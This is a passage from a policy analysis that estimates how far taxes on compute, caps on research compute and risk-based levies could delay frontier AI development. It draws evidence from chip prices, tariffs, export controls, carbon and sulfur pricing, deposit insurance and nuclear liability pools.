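| Time since the start | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 year | 300% | 100% | 41% |
| 2 years | 1,500% | 300% | 100% |
| 3 years | 6,300% | 700% | 183% |

After three years of being taxed, the lab has eight times its original compute, which it would have reached 18 months earlier without the tax.

Growth in AI capabilities could slow by about as much as growth in compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* presents a theoretical model in which the length of the tasks that AI can complete grows at a rate proportional to the growth rate of compute. In this model, going from fourfold to twofold growth in compute would halve both rates, since ln(2) is half of ln(4).

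The highest rates in the table are not realistic. At an elasticity of 0.5, a lab facing a 6,300 percent tax buys an eighth as much compute at 64 times the price, so it spends eight times as much as it would without the tax. OpenAI plans to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, and You estimates that this spending triples every year. On that trend it would spend $1.35 trillion in 2029 without the tax, and eight times that is $10.8 trillion, about a third of US GDP. OpenAI would run out of money long before that and have to cut back more sharply, so its elasticity cannot stay at 0.5 as the tax becomes enormous.

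Even $1.35 trillion is more than the whole AI industry invests in a year. Epoch AI expects that total to approach $1 trillion in 2026 and doubts that the leading labs can keep growing fourfold for long. They have grown partly by taking a larger share of the world's chips, and once little is left to take, they can grow only as fast as chip production.

Anthropic's contracts also suggest slower growth. If its spending kept quadrupling each year from $40 billion, it would use up the $448 billion due by the end of 2030 in about two years, so it will either sign many more contracts or grow more slowly. But forecasts of a slowdown have been wrong before. In its 2025 newsletter, Epoch AI expected construction times to slow the growth of labs' compute stocks, with each tenfold increase adding about a year between planning a model and releasing it. It put the growth of OpenAI's compute spending at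 about 2.2-fold a year, but that spending has since grown faster.

If the labs' growth slowed to 2.5-fold without any tax, holding it to twofold would take a much lower tax. At an elasticity of 1, the rates would be 25 percent after one year, 56 percent after two and 95 percent after three. At 0.5, they would be 56, 144 and 281 percent. In that case, a legislature that had written the rates for fourfold growth into law would slow the labs far more than it intended.

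### When labs raise more money

A lab can also undo part of the tax by finding more money. If it multiplies its compute budget by m, the delay falls to

delay = ln((1 + t) / m) / ln(G)

A 100 percent tax delays a lab by six months if its budget stays the same, by two and a half months if it raises its budget by half, and not at all if it doubles its budget.

Anthropic might be able to double its compute budget to cover a 100 percent tax for about a year. If its compute spending starts at a rate of $40 billion a year and that rate quadruples annually, it will spend about $87 billion over the next 12 months, and the tax would cost another $87 billion. Its reserves and the planned share sale together come to a little over $200 billion. In the second year, the tax would cost about $350 billion, which is more than the reserves and share sale combined, even without subtracting the first year's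 payment. Anthropic also needs the money for chips and data centers it has already ordered, so it would probably start cutting back sooner.

Borrowing has been easy so far. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identifies nearly $50 billion of debt behind a building program that Anthropic announced when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the labs' growth.

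Investors committed $34.5 billion to buy chips that a separate company leases to Anthropic, and they can seize the chips if Anthropic stops paying. The chip designer Broadcom, which profits from the sale, guarantees much of the debt. The largest guaranteed part pays 5.75 percent interest. The $4.5 billion without a guarantee pays 8.5 percent, partly because those investors are also last in line for repayment. A loan to pay a tax would give lenders nothing to repossess, and no supplier would have a reason to guarantee it, so a lab would probably have to pay most of a compute tax from revenue or by selling shares.

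Google and Meta can pay for their labs from the profits of their other businesses, so a tax might slow them less than it would slow OpenAI or Anthropic. But they have less to spare than their size suggests. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that the largest cloud companies expected to spend nearly $700 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, and Epoch AI finds that this investment now uses up most of their operating profits.

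If every lab could raise twice as much money but no more, the government would have to double the price of computing again to get the same result. Cutting growth from fourfold to twofold a year would then take tax rates of 300, 700 and 1,500 percent after one, two and three years.

### The same tax in Gan's model

The delay formula counts how long it takes a lab to recover the compute it lost. Gan instead works out when a lab finishes the takeoff period. With his numbers, the formula for the finishing time T, in months, is

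2^(T/12) = 1 + √(50/x) × (2^(18/12) − 1)

Here x is the percentage of its compute that the lab spends on capability research. At 50 percent, the lab finishes in 18 months. The square root appears because quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of research. The powers of 2 appear because Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, so a lab that keeps x constant doubles its pace every year even without any speedup from better models.

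If x falls to 25 percent, the square root is 1.41 and the right-hand side is 3.59, so the lab finishes after 22.1 months, a delay of 4.1 months. Gan's compute also quadruples every year, so the simple formula gives a delay of six months for the same halving.

The two formulas give different delays because the lab with less compute starts losing time at different points. In the simple formula, it does everything six months late. In Gan's model, it begins the takeoff period on the same day as before, with equally capable models, and loses time only on the research after that. The difference shrinks when more research remains. If the takeoff period lasted five years at full speed, halving research compute would delay its end by 5.8 months.

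| Tax on research compute, with a fixed budget | Simple formula | Gan's formula |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 6 months | 4.1 months |
| 300% | 12 months | 8.6 months |
| 700% | 18 months | 13.5 months |
| 1,500% | 24 months | 18.7 months |

Gan calculates that a 12-month delay requires labs to cut their research share from 50 to 7.7 percent. With a fixed research budget, this would require a tax of about 550 percent, nearly twice the 300 percent in the simple formula. A tax that began just before a short takeoff would therefore have to be higher than one that began years earlier.

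### The price of a one-year delay

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, proposes a limit instead of a tax. Each company would disclose how it uses its compute and move most of it away from capability research. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15 percent cap on the share used for capabilities, starting in January 2027, would delay the intelligence explosion by about a year. By this they mean the period when AI systems that do AI research make progress very fast.

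The lab in Larsen and Dean's example uses 64 percent of its compute for capability research before the change. Cutting that to 15 percent divides research compute by 4.3. For that cut, the simple formula gives a delay of 12.6 months, close to their estimate, and Gan's gives about nine months if full speed again takes 18 months. The agreement is encouraging, but the 64 percent is illustrative and wasn't measured at a real lab. Larsen and Dean call their estimate rough and say they published quickly because the matter was urgent.

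If a lab's research budget were fixed, a tax of about 330 percent would cut its research compute as much as the cap would. A lab that spent $25.6 billion a year on research compute (64 percent of $40 billion) would get $6 billion of compute and pay $19.6 billion in tax. Under the cap, it would keep the $19.6 billion and could use the freed chips for customers or safety research.

The required tax depends heavily on the elasticity. The table shows the rounded tax rates that would delay frontier AI by a year under each approach. The middle column shows the rate that would cut research compute as much as Larsen and Dean's cap does.

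| Price elasticity | Simple formula | Same cut as the 15 percent cap | Gan's formula |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1,500% | 1,700% | 4,100% |
| 1 | 300% | 330% | 550% |
| 2 | 100% | 110% | 150% |

Nobody knows which row's elasticity describes frontier labs, and choosing the wrong row changes the tax rate much more than choosing the wrong column. If a legislature assumed an elasticity of 1 and set the tax at 300 percent to get a one-year delay, the actual delay would be six months with a true elasticity of 0.5 and two years with a true elasticity of 2. A cap on the amount of research compute doesn't have this problem.

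The elasticity also depends on what the law taxes. If it taxes only research, a lab may cut research sharply, because it can earn money by using the chips to serve customers instead. If it taxes all compute, switching doesn't avoid the tax, so the lab has less reason to favor one use over the other. The response would also probably be weaker in the first year than in the third. A lab with a five-year lease on its chips owes the rent even if it leaves them idle, so at first a tax would mostly affect new orders.

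Larsen and Dean write that a one-year delay is "most likely insufficient to prevent AI takeover", and they want governments to use the time to agree on stricter and longer-lasting rules. By the simple formula, a two-year delay would require a tax of 1,500 percent at an elasticity of 1.

### The rates in the 2026 bills

The taxes that American legislators proposed or passed in 2026 would add at most about 3 percent to the cost of a training run. The table shows the delays those added costs would cause, assuming that the taxes apply to all of a lab's compute, that the lab pays them in full and that its compute would otherwise quadruple every year.

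| Measure | Added cost | Delay at elasticity 0.5 | Delay at elasticity 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Virginia's electricity tax | 0.8% | 1 day | 4 days |
| Salinas's electricity tax | 0.75% | 1 day | 4 days |
| Wyden's revenue tax, at an assumed 3 percent | 3% | 4 days | 16 days |
| Warner's slower deductions | At most 2.9% | At most 4 days | At most 15 days |
| Casar's tax on tokens or AI revenue | 0% | None | None |

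Warner's figure is a maximum because his bill affects only new equipment, which is just part of the cost of compute. If Casar's 2 percent tax also covered the tokens that labs process for their own research, it might add 3 to 10 days. The unknown elasticity hardly matters, because even at an extraordinarily high elasticity of 5, Wyden's tax would delay a lab by less than six weeks.

A high top rate doesn't guarantee a long delay either. The invented schedule used earlier to illustrate felipecalerof's proposal has a top rate of 100 percent, but a lab with a fixed research budget of $6 billion could still buy $5.1 billion worth of compute, because it would pay a tax of 20 percent or nothing on most of its purchases. Its delay would be about six weeks, compared with six months under a 100 percent tax on all purchases.

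A state would have to add $2 to the cost of each chip-hour to get that six-month delay from an electricity tax, assuming an elasticity of 1. For a chip that draws 1.5 kilowatts, that means a tax of $1.33 per kilowatt-hour, about 120 times Virginia's rate. Unless the law exempted them, hospitals and banks that run their own data centers would pay the tax too, and their electricity would cost about 17 times as much as before.

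## How companies responded when computing or carbon became dearer

The tax needed for a one-year delay could be 100 percent or well over 1,000 percent, depending on how far labs cut back when compute becomes more expensive. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of that elasticity for AI labs. The nearest figure is 1.3, for information and communications technology in general, from a study by Cette and colleagues cited in ITIF's *Economic Consequences of Section 232 Tariffs on Semiconductor Imports* (2026). At that elasticity, the delay formula would put the required tax at about 190 percent. But the category includes phones and laptops, which people can put off buying without falling behind competitors, so AI labs may cut back less.

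The alternative is to look at how companies responded to actual price changes. There have been several since 2025, though none is a clean test of a tax.

### Rents, memory and servers

The hourly price of an H100 chip on a one-year contract rose almost 40 percent, from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. In January 2026, Amazon raised its price for reserved blocks of newer H200 chips by about 15 percent. Memory prices rose much faster. In February, the market researcher TrendForce forecast that contract prices for ordinary DRAM, the working memory in computers, would rise by 90 to 95 percent in a single quarter.

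The frontier labs kept buying computing capacity. Anthropic took $5 billion of short-term capacity at a premium in the third quarter. Companies selling cheaper products cut back instead. The market researcher IDC forecast that smartphone shipments would fall by about 13 percent in 2026, mainly because of the memory shortage.

Labs' own demand caused much of the increase in price, so their growing use of compute doesn't show that they ignore prices. Suppose labs use 100 million chip-hours at $2 each and their price elasticity of demand is 1. Better models then double the amount they want at that price to 200 million, but suppliers can provide only 150 million, so the price rises to $2.67. The price has risen by a third and use by half, but the higher price has kept use a quarter below what it would have been at $2. A tax raises the price without making compute more valuable, so labs would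 respond to it differently.

Server imports are also misleading because an AI server in 2025 did far more work than an ordinary server in 2019. CCIA's *Applying Semiconductor and Server Tariffs to Data Centers* (2026), from a trade association for technology companies, reports that the number of processing units imported from Mexico fell by 9 percent between 2019 and 2025, while their average value rose three and a half times. Taken at face value, these numbers imply an elasticity below 0.1, but companies were buying much more computing with fewer machines.

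### A tariff that spared data centers

The US has had a 25 percent tariff on some AI chips, including Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, since January 15, 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump imposes 25% tariff on imports of some advanced computing chips* (2026). The rate is far higher than any in the AI tax bills, but it has barely affected American labs because the proclamation exempts chips for US data centers. The proclamation, published as the Federal Register's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), also exempts chips for startups, repairs, and research and development in the US.

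In the first half of 2026, importers paid little or no tariff on $143.2 billion of computer processing units brought into the United States (Hsiao 2026, *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*). A 25 percent charge on all of them would have cost about $36 billion.

The exemption may not last. The Commerce Department was due to update the president on the data center chip market by July 1 but had published nothing by late August (Stan 2026, *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*). In September, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said a broad tariff was coming, with exemptions for companies that commit to manufacturing in the US (Law360, *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*). Companies that expect such a tariff have a reason to import chips early, so the threat of one can temporarily raise purchases.

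CCIA's *Applying Semiconductor Tariffs to Data Centers* (2026) is the most detailed forecast of what would happen without the exemption. It estimates that 78 percent of data center spending goes to computing equipment and that the US imports 80 percent of this equipment. A 25 percent tariff on chips and servers would therefore add 15.6 percent (0.78 × 0.80 × 25) to the cost of a data center. CCIA then assumes that companies would cancel, postpone past 2030 or move abroad some of their planned US building from 2026 to 2030, with the share varying by company. The last column, added here, converts each assumption into an elasticity.

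| Who is building | Share of planned building | Assumed reduction | Implied elasticity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large cloud companies using their own cash | 60% | 10% | 0.7 |
| Developers and AI specialists using debt | 30% | 40% | 3.5 |
| Others | 10% | 20% | 1.5 |
| All builders | 100% | 20% | 1.5 |

CCIA opposes the tariff, and it didn't measure any of these reductions. Some of the building would continue in other countries, so the world's computing would shrink by less than the table shows. The contrast between the first two rows is more believable than the exact numbers, because a company that has promised lenders a certain return has less room to absorb a higher cost. In October, CCIA doubled its estimate of the investment at risk, from $450 billion to $900 billion. It had raised its forecast of total building and moved the period to 2027–2031, but it kept the 15.6 percent figure.

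In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the US government 15 percent of their revenue from certain chips sold in China. In December, President Trump said he would allow sales of the more powerful H200 there for a 25 percent cut, which the government collects through the January tariff as the chips pass through the US on their way from Taiwan.

Nvidia sold only about $50 million of the H20, the chip covered by the first deal, in the quarter that ended in October 2025. By late February 2026 it had earned nothing from the H200 in China. The charge was probably not the main reason for the low sales, since Chinese officials had been discouraging companies from buying Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia said it didn't know whether China would let the H200 in.

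### When money became dearer

Labs and their suppliers finance much of their computing by borrowing or selling shares, so a higher cost of capital also makes compute more expensive. Suppose a company borrows $1 billion for chips and repays it in five equal yearly payments. At 8 percent interest it pays about $250 million a year, and at 10 percent about $264 million. The two extra percentage points raise its payments about as much as a 5 percent tax on the chips would.

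Capital became scarcer in the autumn of 2026. Between October 6 and November 20, Nvidia's shares fell by 47.5 percent and the Nasdaq index by 17.9 percent, according to Bomey (2026), in *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff*. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, shows that AI-related debt issuance by companies worldwide had already fallen from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September.

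OpenAI cut the target for its latest funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion and the valuation it expected from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion (Ma (2026), *AI boom hits a wall on Wall Street*). At the lower valuation, each dollar invested buys 12 percent more of the company. But investors had committed only about $11 billion (Ma (2026), *The AI boom is facing another supply crunch*). The smaller target therefore reflects how much investors would provide, not how much compute OpenAI wanted at the new price. A tax would not limit funding in this way unless it also deterred investors.

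Smaller cloud companies that rent out AI chips, known as neoclouds, suffered most. By November 5, shares in CoreWeave and Nebius had lost at least half their value since early October (Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026)). The cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default reached a record. That day, Amazon's shares fell only 2.5 percent and Alphabet's 2 percent.

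The largest companies were still planning to spend more. Five were on course to spend as much as $828 billion on infrastructure in 2026, according to *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), and Ma reports plans for over $1 trillion in 2027. The credit rating agency S&P expected Meta's investment to rise from $140 billion in 2026 to more than $225 billion in 2027, though it warned that it might downgrade the company's debt. Meta responded to the tighter market by trying to raise money sooner, before other companies took the available funds.

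These plans date from late October, before the steepest falls, and the companies may since have revised them. Demand still looked strong in November, when Nvidia raised its revenue outlook. Bomey reports that Anthropic also sold its shares that month at $83, above its expected range of $70 to $78. If it sold all 801 million planned shares, it raised about $66 billion during the slump.

Nobody can attribute these responses to the cost of capital alone, because too many things changed at once. Interest rates had risen in late summer. The S&P 500 fell 4.4 percent after voters backed limits on data centers in the midterm elections (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*). Nvidia also lost its chief executive to a scandal and faced an investigation of its accounts. MacCarthy and Klaus (2026), in *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers*, argue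 that investors had lost confidence weeks before the election because AI revenue looked too small to justify the spending.

MacCarthy and Klaus expect scarcer data centers to weaken the race. As training becomes more expensive for everyone, each lab has less reason to fear that a rival's next model will take its customers, so it can spend less on its own training. Gan's model supports charging every lab at once for the same reason. The argument is plausible, but labs have not yet behaved this way. Expensive compute might also make labs more willing to accept a common slowdown. Hsiao (2026), in *AI slowdown calls expose the financial strain of the frontier race*, notes that a slowdown could ease their finances, but finds no public evidence that costs motivated their calls for one in September.

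Business customers have already responded to high AI bills by moving to cheaper models that anyone can download and using software to choose a model for each task, according to MacCarthy and Klaus. This lets them save money while still using AI, much as a lab might look for cheaper ways to train models.

### Chinese labs under export controls

The US has banned sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Chinese labs could still buy weaker chips legally, rent better ones in other countries or buy smuggled ones, so the restrictions acted more like a very high price than a complete ban. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese lab DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the embargo on chips, not money.

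DeepSeek put great effort into efficiency when it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. Its engineers wrote software that moved data between chips while the chips were calculating, so the slow connections wasted less time. They did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which take half the memory of the usual 16-bit ones. The model uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token.

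The final training run took about 2.8 million chip-hours. Meta had used 30.8 million, about eleven times as many, for the largest version of Llama 3.1, a roughly comparable model released five months earlier. If methods generally improve threefold a year, five months of progress would account for only about a 1.6-fold difference.

That comparison probably overstates the effect of the controls, because Meta's model was not especially efficient. In a January 2025 essay, Amodei wrote that V3 came close to American models seven to ten months older, and that its lower cost was roughly in line with the usual decline in costs. DeepSeek would have wanted to save compute even without the controls, as every lab does.

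Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. The best Chinese models were still some months behind in December 2026. Chip controls explain only part of this gap, since Chinese labs also have less money. But access to chips matters a great deal. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported in November 2026 that the Chinese lab Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses access to foreign data centers, which a new US rule restricts.

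The gap probably understates how much a rise in chip prices would slow the frontier, because a lab that is behind can copy published methods and train its models on the answers of better ones. If a tax slowed every leading lab, the leader would have no more advanced lab to copy from.

### Better methods in place of compute

A lab can offset a tax on compute by using a more efficient method. Finding one takes experiments, and the more compute those experiments need, the harder it is for the lab to offset the tax.

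In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimated how much computing went into developing 36 innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. All of them concern pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. For each innovation, Barnett added up the operations in the original paper's experiments and estimated the combined speed of the chips the researchers used.

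He then asked which innovations would have been possible under a cap. If no research team could have used more operations than OpenAI needed to train GPT-2, its 2019 model, about half would still have been possible. A limit of eight H100 chips per team gives about the same result. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no operations, because they are faster ways of doing the same mathematics and researchers could check them without training a whole model.

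The operations cost very little at today's prices. The table below is based on the same assumptions as before: an H100 costs $2 an hour, and researchers use 30 percent of its capacity.

| Research | Operations | Cost without a tax | Cost with a 300% tax |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transformer, the design behind most language models (2017) | 4 × 10^19 | $74 | $296 |
| FlashAttention, a faster way to run part of that design (2022) | 6.2 × 10^20 | $1,150 | $4,600 |
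| Median innovation in 2028, if the trend continues | 10^24 | $1.9 million | $7.4 million |

A frontier lab would not give up an innovation as important as the transformer to save $222, but the published experiments are only part of the cost. Barnett couldn't count failed attempts or most of the later tests that show whether a method still works in a large model. He also had no access to the private research of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which may need far more compute. However, researchers short of compute would run smaller experiments and stop bad ones sooner, so a cap might block fewer innovations than he calculated.

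The last row may matter most for a future tax. For innovations that needed a significant number of operations, that number grew about 2.5-fold a year. Barnett thinks that caps near the levels projected for 2028 could slow the improvement of methods, although they would be 10 to 100 times lower than what labs used to train frontier models in 2025. He also concludes that export controls are unlikely to slow this kind of research in rival countries, because those countries already have enough chips for it.

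Methods may be improving faster than Barnett assumed. He used an estimate of about threefold a year, but Ho and colleagues estimated about sixfold in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025). Suppose a lab's compute grows fourfold a year, its methods improve sixfold a year, and its elasticity is 1. A 300 percent tax would then set the lab's compute back 12 months but delay a given capability by about five months, as long as the tax didn't slow the search for better methods.

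In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms were the main source of recent growth in capabilities. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. A limit of 10^27 operations per run would have stopped none of these models, and a tax starting at 10^26 would not have applied to them.

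Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both statements can be true if labs use most of their compute to find better methods and a small part to train the models they release, as Denain and Wu's estimates suggest. A tax on final training runs would then push labs further toward research.

### What carbon and sulfur prices did

Economists have much better evidence on carbon prices than on computing prices. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of ex-post evaluations on the effectiveness of carbon pricing* (Döbbeling-Hildebrandt et al., 2024) combined 80 studies of 21 carbon taxes and permit markets. The studies compared emissions under a carbon price with an estimate of what they would have been without one. At least 17 of the 21 schemes reduced emissions, and the statistically significant reductions ranged from 5 to 21 percent. Journals are more likely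 to publish studies that find an effect, and correcting for this lowered the range to 4 to 15 percent.

These results are encouraging for climate policy because most of the carbon prices were low, but reductions of the same size would have only a modest effect on AI. If a lab's compute quadruples every year, cutting it by 5 percent delays the lab by about two weeks, and cutting it by 21 percent delays it by about two months. The review also lists the elasticity of emissions as a gap in the evidence, so even with 80 studies, economists can't say with much confidence how far a higher carbon price would reduce emissions.

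The best-known comparison between pricing and direct rules comes from sulfur dioxide, which causes acid rain. In 1995 the US began giving power plants tradable permits under a national cap. Schmalensee and Stavins's *The SO2 Allowance Trading System* (2013) reports that power plants' emissions fell by 36 percent between 1990 and 2004, although coal plants generated 25 percent more electricity. Because the cap set the total, the fall doesn't measure how plants respond to a price. Cheaper rail transport had also made low-sulfur coal from the western US affordable for many plants, and some would have switched to it without the permit program.

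Trading changed where emissions were cut and how much the cuts cost. *The impact of trading on the costs and benefits of the Acid Rain Program* (Chan, Chupp, Cropper and Muller, 2018) compared the program in 2002 with a uniform emissions standard that would have produced the same total emissions. Trading saved roughly $200 million a year. But it let plants in the crowded East buy permits from plants in the West, where fewer people breathed the pollution. Compared with a program without trading, this added more than $2 billion of damage to health. This resembles felipecalerof's worry about letting the highest bidder have the compute.

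The US enforced its sulfur program in a way that would suit AI well. Power plants had to measure their emissions continuously, and the automatic fine for each ton without a permit began at $2,000, when permits cost around $100 to $200. Nearly all plants complied. Even a very rich lab would have little reason to cheat if the fine were ten times the tax and the government could count the lab's computing operations as reliably as it counted sulfur.

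The incentives of power companies and AI labs are much less similar. A power plant that burned cleaner coal still sold the same electricity, and regulators often let it pass the cost on to customers. A lab that trains less may lose customers to its rivals, so it has a stronger reason to keep training and pay the tax than a power company does to keep polluting and pay for it.

The European carbon market also increased patenting of low-carbon technology by as much as 10 percent among the companies it covered, according to *Environmental Policy and Directed Technological Change* (Calel and Dechezleprêtre, 2016). A compute tax would probably encourage research into cheaper training methods, and labs in countries without the tax could use any that were published.

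## Charges scaled to assessed risk

Under the US sulfur program, a permit to pollute cost the same in the crowded East as in the less populated West, even though pollution in the East could harm more people. A compute tax has a similar weakness because a lab would pay the same for a chip-hour whether it was training a model under close monitoring or letting an unmonitored model run its experiments. A risk levy would charge more for the unmonitored work.

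An assessor scores the risk of each developer or model, and the law sets a rate for each score. The assessor repeats the scoring after a year or a major change. The developer pays the rate on a base such as its research compute, so it can lower its bill by using less compute or earning a better score. No government appears to charge AI labs this way, but American banks have paid deposit insurance premiums based on their assessed risk since 1993.

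### Deposit insurance

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) repays depositors when an American bank fails, using a fund that the banks pay into. For nearly 60 years every bank paid the same rate, so careful banks subsidized reckless ones. After the bank failures of the 1980s, Congress told the FDIC to charge by risk, as Garnett, Henry and colleagues (2020) recount in *A History of Risk-Based Premiums at the FDIC*. A bank's yearly premium is now

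premium = rate × (average total assets − average tangible equity)

The amount in brackets is roughly what the bank owes to depositors and lenders. To help set the rate, examiners grade the bank from 1 (best) to 5 on six subjects. For a small bank, capital and management each count for 25 percent of the average grade and asset quality for 20 percent, according to LegalFix's *Section 327.16*. Earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk count for 10 percent each. A bank with a 4 for management and a 2 for everything else averages 2.5. The FDIC combines this average with financial ratios, such as the share of loans in trouble.

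Established community banks currently pay 5 to 32 cents per $100, before some adjustments, according to Summers, a risk specialist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City. A bank with a base of $1 billion would pay $500,000 to $3.2 million a year at those rates.

Premiums rise much less steeply than risk. In 2007 the FDIC began sorting banks into four categories, and it later counted how many banks in each failed within five years.

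| Risk category | Rate per $100 of deposits, 2007–2008 | Failed within five years, 2007–2012 data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| I (safest) | 5 to 7 cents | 0.5% in the safest quarter, 4.6% in the riskiest |
| II | 10 cents | 4.8% |
| III | 28 cents | 13.1% |
| IV (riskiest) | 43 cents | 60.6% |

The FDIC charged a bank in its worst category at most nine times the rate it charged one in the safest quarter of its best category, even though the first bank was about 120 times as likely to fail. It undercharged risky banks on purpose, because a premium that matched the risk could push a weak bank into failure. A government that wants to slow dangerous research has less reason to undercharge, although a lab short of money might cut its safety staff first.

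For a decade, most banks paid nothing for deposit insurance. A 1996 law barred the FDIC from charging well-capitalized, highly rated banks once its fund reached 1.25 percent of insured deposits, and about 95 percent of banks qualified. By 2005, more than 1,100 new banks holding $262 billion in deposits had never paid a premium. Congress ended the ban in 2006, but a full fund still creates pressure to cut rates. ABA Banking Journal (2026) reports that in June 2026, with the fund above its legal minimum, the FDIC proposed cutting rates by 2 cents per $100 for small banks and 1 cent for large ones. A levy meant to change how labs behave should therefore not depend on how much money the government needs.

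Banks respond to these premiums. *Insurance Pricing, Distortions, and Moral Hazard* (Shoukry, 2024) studied a period when the FDIC changed premiums for different banks at different times. The differences gave banks strong incentives to take less risk, and higher premiums cost them far more than they could have earned by taking extra risk. Banks also exploited gaps in the rules to pay less.

Higher premiums also slowed banks' loan growth. In *The Procyclicality of FDIC Deposit Insurance Premiums*, Hess and Rhee (2022) compared banks and credit unions during the financial crisis, because credit unions don't pay FDIC premiums. After premiums rose by 7 cents per $100, banks' loan growth fell by 1.6 percent the next quarter, according to ABA Banking Journal's account of the study.

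A small charge can have a large effect on an activity that earns little. Rezende (2019), in *Deposit Insurance Premiums and Arbitrage*, estimates that raising premiums by 1 cent per $100 cut the average bank's excess reserves, the money it keeps at the central bank beyond what is required, from $6 million to $1 million. Banks earned only a thin margin on those reserves. Frontier labs expect to earn much more from their research, so a small levy would affect them less.

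### Capital surcharges on the largest banks

The largest banks face another charge, which rises with the damage their failure would do to the financial system. They don't pay it to the government. Instead they must finance more of their business with shareholders' money, which costs more than borrowing but absorbs losses. In the US, the Federal Reserve works out a score:

score = sum of (each indicator × a fixed coefficient)

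The indicators measure size, links to other financial firms, business abroad, complexity and short-term borrowing. Under the schedule the Federal Reserve adopted in 2015, a score from 130 to 229 adds 1 percentage point to the bank's capital requirement, and each further 100 points adds half a percentage point. A bank with $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets needs another $5 billion of shareholders' money if its score rises from 429 to 430.

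The Federal Reserve calculates the score every quarter, but only the year-end score counts toward the surcharge, as *G-Sib regime* explains. A bank just above a threshold can therefore save billions in capital by lowering its score for a few weeks. Berry, Khan and Rezende compared the largest US banks with others before and after the surcharges began in 2016, in *How Do Global Systemically Important Banks*. They found that the largest banks mainly cut the face value of their privately traded derivatives in the fourth quarter. This is one of 13 indicators, according to Rezende's slides on the research. The banks had less to gain from cutting their size or short-term borrowing at year-end, because the rule uses averages for those.

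Other countries' banks do the same. Pliszka and Schlam, in the Bundesbank paper *Do G-SIBs engage in window-dressing behavior?*, find that the largest banks worldwide cut the exposures behind their scores at year-end by about twice as much as other banks, then reverse the cuts early in the new year. The pattern is strongest near the thresholds. In the European Union, a few banks appear to have avoided the surcharge altogether in some years, according to the Bank for International Settlements' *Is window dressing by banks systemically important?*

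The Financial Services Forum, a trade group for the largest US banks, argues in *GSIB Scores and Window Dressing* that US data from 2018 to 2023 don't clearly show systematic window dressing. But international regulators were convinced enough to propose replacing year-end figures with averages, preferably of daily figures, Retail Banker International reports in *Big banks called out for window dressing their balance sheets*.

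If assessors came every December, an AI lab could lower its charge by restricting its riskiest internal models in November and restoring them in January. Random inspection dates would make this harder.

### The nuclear operators' shared bill

American nuclear operators share a charge that needs no score. Each buys about $500 million of private insurance per site. If an accident costs more than that, the Price-Anderson Act makes every operator contribute. With about 95 reactors in the pool, the charge is

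charge per reactor = (damage − $500 million) / 95

The law limits the charge for each accident to about $158 million per reactor, plus a 5 percent surcharge if the claims and legal costs exceed the pool. It also limits the charge to about $25 million in any one year. An accident that caused $8 billion of damage would cost owners $79 million per reactor. The pool runs out at about $16 billion, after which Congress would have to decide who pays.

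The charge is the same for well-run and badly run plants, so it gives operators a reason to watch each other. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, operators created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and reports to their chief executives. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees credits peer pressure through the institute with much of the industry's later improvement in safety. Federal regulators also tightened their rules in those years, so it is hard to tell how much the shared charge contributed.

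Sharing the cost weakens an operator's incentive to prevent accidents, because the owner of a single reactor pays only about 1 percent of the pooled cost even when its own reactor causes the accident. Three AI labs in an equal pool would have a strong reason to inspect one another, but each would pay only a third of the pooled cost of its own mistakes. The labs would also pay after the accident, when some of them may be unable to.

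### Prices from insurers and courts

*We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, August 2026) proposed that insurers estimate the cost of hypothetical AI disasters, as they already do for terrorism. Each year the US Treasury describes an imaginary attack in detail and asks insurers what they would have to pay. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a cargo plane into data centers in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider for up to a week. All but small insurers must take part, and at least 90 percent respond. Estimated losses in one earlier scenario, an attack on nuclear plants, exceeded $240 billion. The whole terrorism insurance program costs the government only $4 million to $7 million a year.

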